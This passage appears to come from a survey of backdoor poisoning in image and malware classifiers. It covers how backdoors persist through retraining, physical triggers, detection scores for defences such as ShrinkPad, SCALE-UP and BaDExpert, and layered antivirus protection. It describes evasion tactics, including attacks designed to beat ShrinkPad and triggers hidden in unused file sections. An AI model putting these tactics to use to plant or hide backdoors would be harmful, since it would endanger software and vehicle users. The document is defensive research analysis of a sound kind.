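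The way the firm updates its classifier also affects whether an old backdoor survives. If the firm retrains from scratch on a growing collection of files, the poisoned files stay in the collection and can plant the backdoor in every new version. If it only fine-tunes on recent files, the backdoor may fade unless the attacker keeps submitting more poisoned files. No malware study discussed so far has followed a backdoor through a long series of updates, though such an experiment would be valuable.

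### Cameras, stickers and image files

Most image experiments add the trigger to a stored file, so the model receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. A trigger on a real object has to survive distance, angle, lighting, the camera and often file compression. Gu and colleagues' stop-sign sticker also worked on a real sign they photographed, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

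Abbasi and colleagues summarise experiments that used sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and sticky notes as triggers. These objects were highly effective under many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. An attack success rate measured on edited files may therefore overstate what an attacker could do with a physical object.

Attackers can prepare for such changes, which can also help them evade a defence. ShrinkPad shrinks each picture and adds a border, so a patch no longer appears where it did during training. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Guo and colleagues, ShrinkPad had an AUROC of 0.951 against an ordinary BadNets patch but only 0.631 against an attack designed to work when the trigger's position and appearance vary. SCALE-UP, which doesn't depend on the patch's position, scored about 0.97 against both.

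Compression such as JPEG discards fine detail and probably weakens faint triggers more than a bold patch. The closest evidence in these experiments is that random noise sharply reduced the success of the attack designed to evade SCALE-UP but had little effect on the ordinary patch. A trigger that works in an uncompressed photograph may fail after a website resizes and compresses the file, and the operator may then wrongly credit the defence. A fair test would send clean and triggered pictures through the same camera and compression, with and without the defence.

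### Where the trusted data comes from

Most of these methods need clean examples to repair a model or set a threshold. Abad and colleagues describe access to clean data not used in training as a standard assumption in the literature. *BaDExpert* suggests several sources: the test data that comes with a model, photographs taken in a secure environment, real inputs checked by hand, and programs that pick out clean samples from a suspect collection.

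The first of these is a poor choice for a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier, since the supplier could tamper with the test data as easily as with the model. Automatic selection is uncertain because Metasift's results were uneven in the benchmark by Abad and colleagues. New photographs are more trustworthy, and taking a few thousand pictures of road signs is realistic.

The number of clean pictures also matters. Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert's AUROC was about 0.95 with 400 clean pictures, 0.90 with 200 and 0.73 with 100. With 100, SCALE-UP did better, at about 0.80.

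Trusted software is harder to collect. D'Onghia and colleagues took harmless programs from new installations of Windows 10 and from online software collections, and discarded any that an antivirus engine flagged. They kept malware only if at least 90% of the engines flagged it. This is a sensible way to get correct labels, but it leaves out the disputed files, which are the hardest for a detector to classify. It also can't exclude clean-label poison, which the engines correctly pass as harmless.

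A firm could tune its filter on programs obtained directly from known developers, since an attacker would find these hard to alter. But this set would contain few of the obscure programs that customers also use, so the filter might wrongly flag many of them. The firm would also have to renew the set regularly because software changes, whereas photographs of road signs stay useful for longer.

### Whether another layer would stop the file

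A product rarely relies on its classifier alone. D'Onghia and colleagues point out that antivirus programs often combine several techniques, including matching signatures of known malware, applying rules of thumb and observing what a program does when it runs. A backdoor trigger that fools the classifier doesn't change the program's behaviour, so another technique may still stop the program. An image classifier may have similar support, for example if a car checks a road sign against its map.

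If a trigger gets 99% of malware past the classifier and other security layers independently catch 80% of malware, about 20% of triggered files get through. On this view, published attack success rates greatly overstate the danger to customers.

The assumption that the layers miss malware independently is weak, because an attacker can buy the product and keep altering a file until the other layers miss it too. Running every file to observe its behaviour also takes too many resources, according to D'Onghia and colleagues, and some malware behaves harmlessly while it is being watched. If a firm uses the classifier to decide which files to run and observe, a backdoor in the classifier lets malware past both layers.

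Some layers would block particular triggers. D'Onghia and colleagues discuss a cleaning step, sketched by other researchers, that overwrites a program's non-code sections with zeros. D'Onghia's team hides the triggers in its own attacks at the end of a file or in unused space between sections, and the step would remove them. The other researchers saw no loss of accuracy, but most of their programs were unpacked. Packed malware often hides its code in unusual sections, so the step could make real malware harder to recognise.

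Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful selection of data, checks on where a model came from, filtering at run time and continuous monitoring. This is sound advice, but it doesn't show how many triggered files such a combination would stop. None of the malware experiments described here ran triggered malware against a complete commercial product containing a backdoored classifier. The nearest real case is the Cylance bypass, where BlackBerry and the researchers disagreed about whether the technique defeated the whole product.

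### Known cases in deployed classifiers

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a planted backdoor in a deployed image or malware classifier. The Cylance weakness came from ordinary training, not from poisoning. In their summary, Reese and colleagues illustrate the threat to security software with a hypothetical attack on a network intrusion detector.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare. Malware authors have easier options, including ordinary evasion, which doesn't require them to plant files months in advance and hope that a firm trains on them. D'Onghia and colleagues also describe routes that need inside access, such as a dishonest employee who changes labels or a competitor that supplies a detection engine to other antivirus firms. Such attacks would be powerful but risky for the people involved.

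A lack of reported backdoor attacks is weaker evidence that they are rare than it would be for most kinds of attack, because a successful backdoor is hard to notice. A malware classifier misses some files every day, and a malicious file containing the trigger looks like any other miss. To identify the backdoor, a firm would have to keep the missed file, the version of the classifier that passed it and that version's training data. It could then look for training files with the same unusual features, retrain without them, and check whether the new classifier catches the malware.
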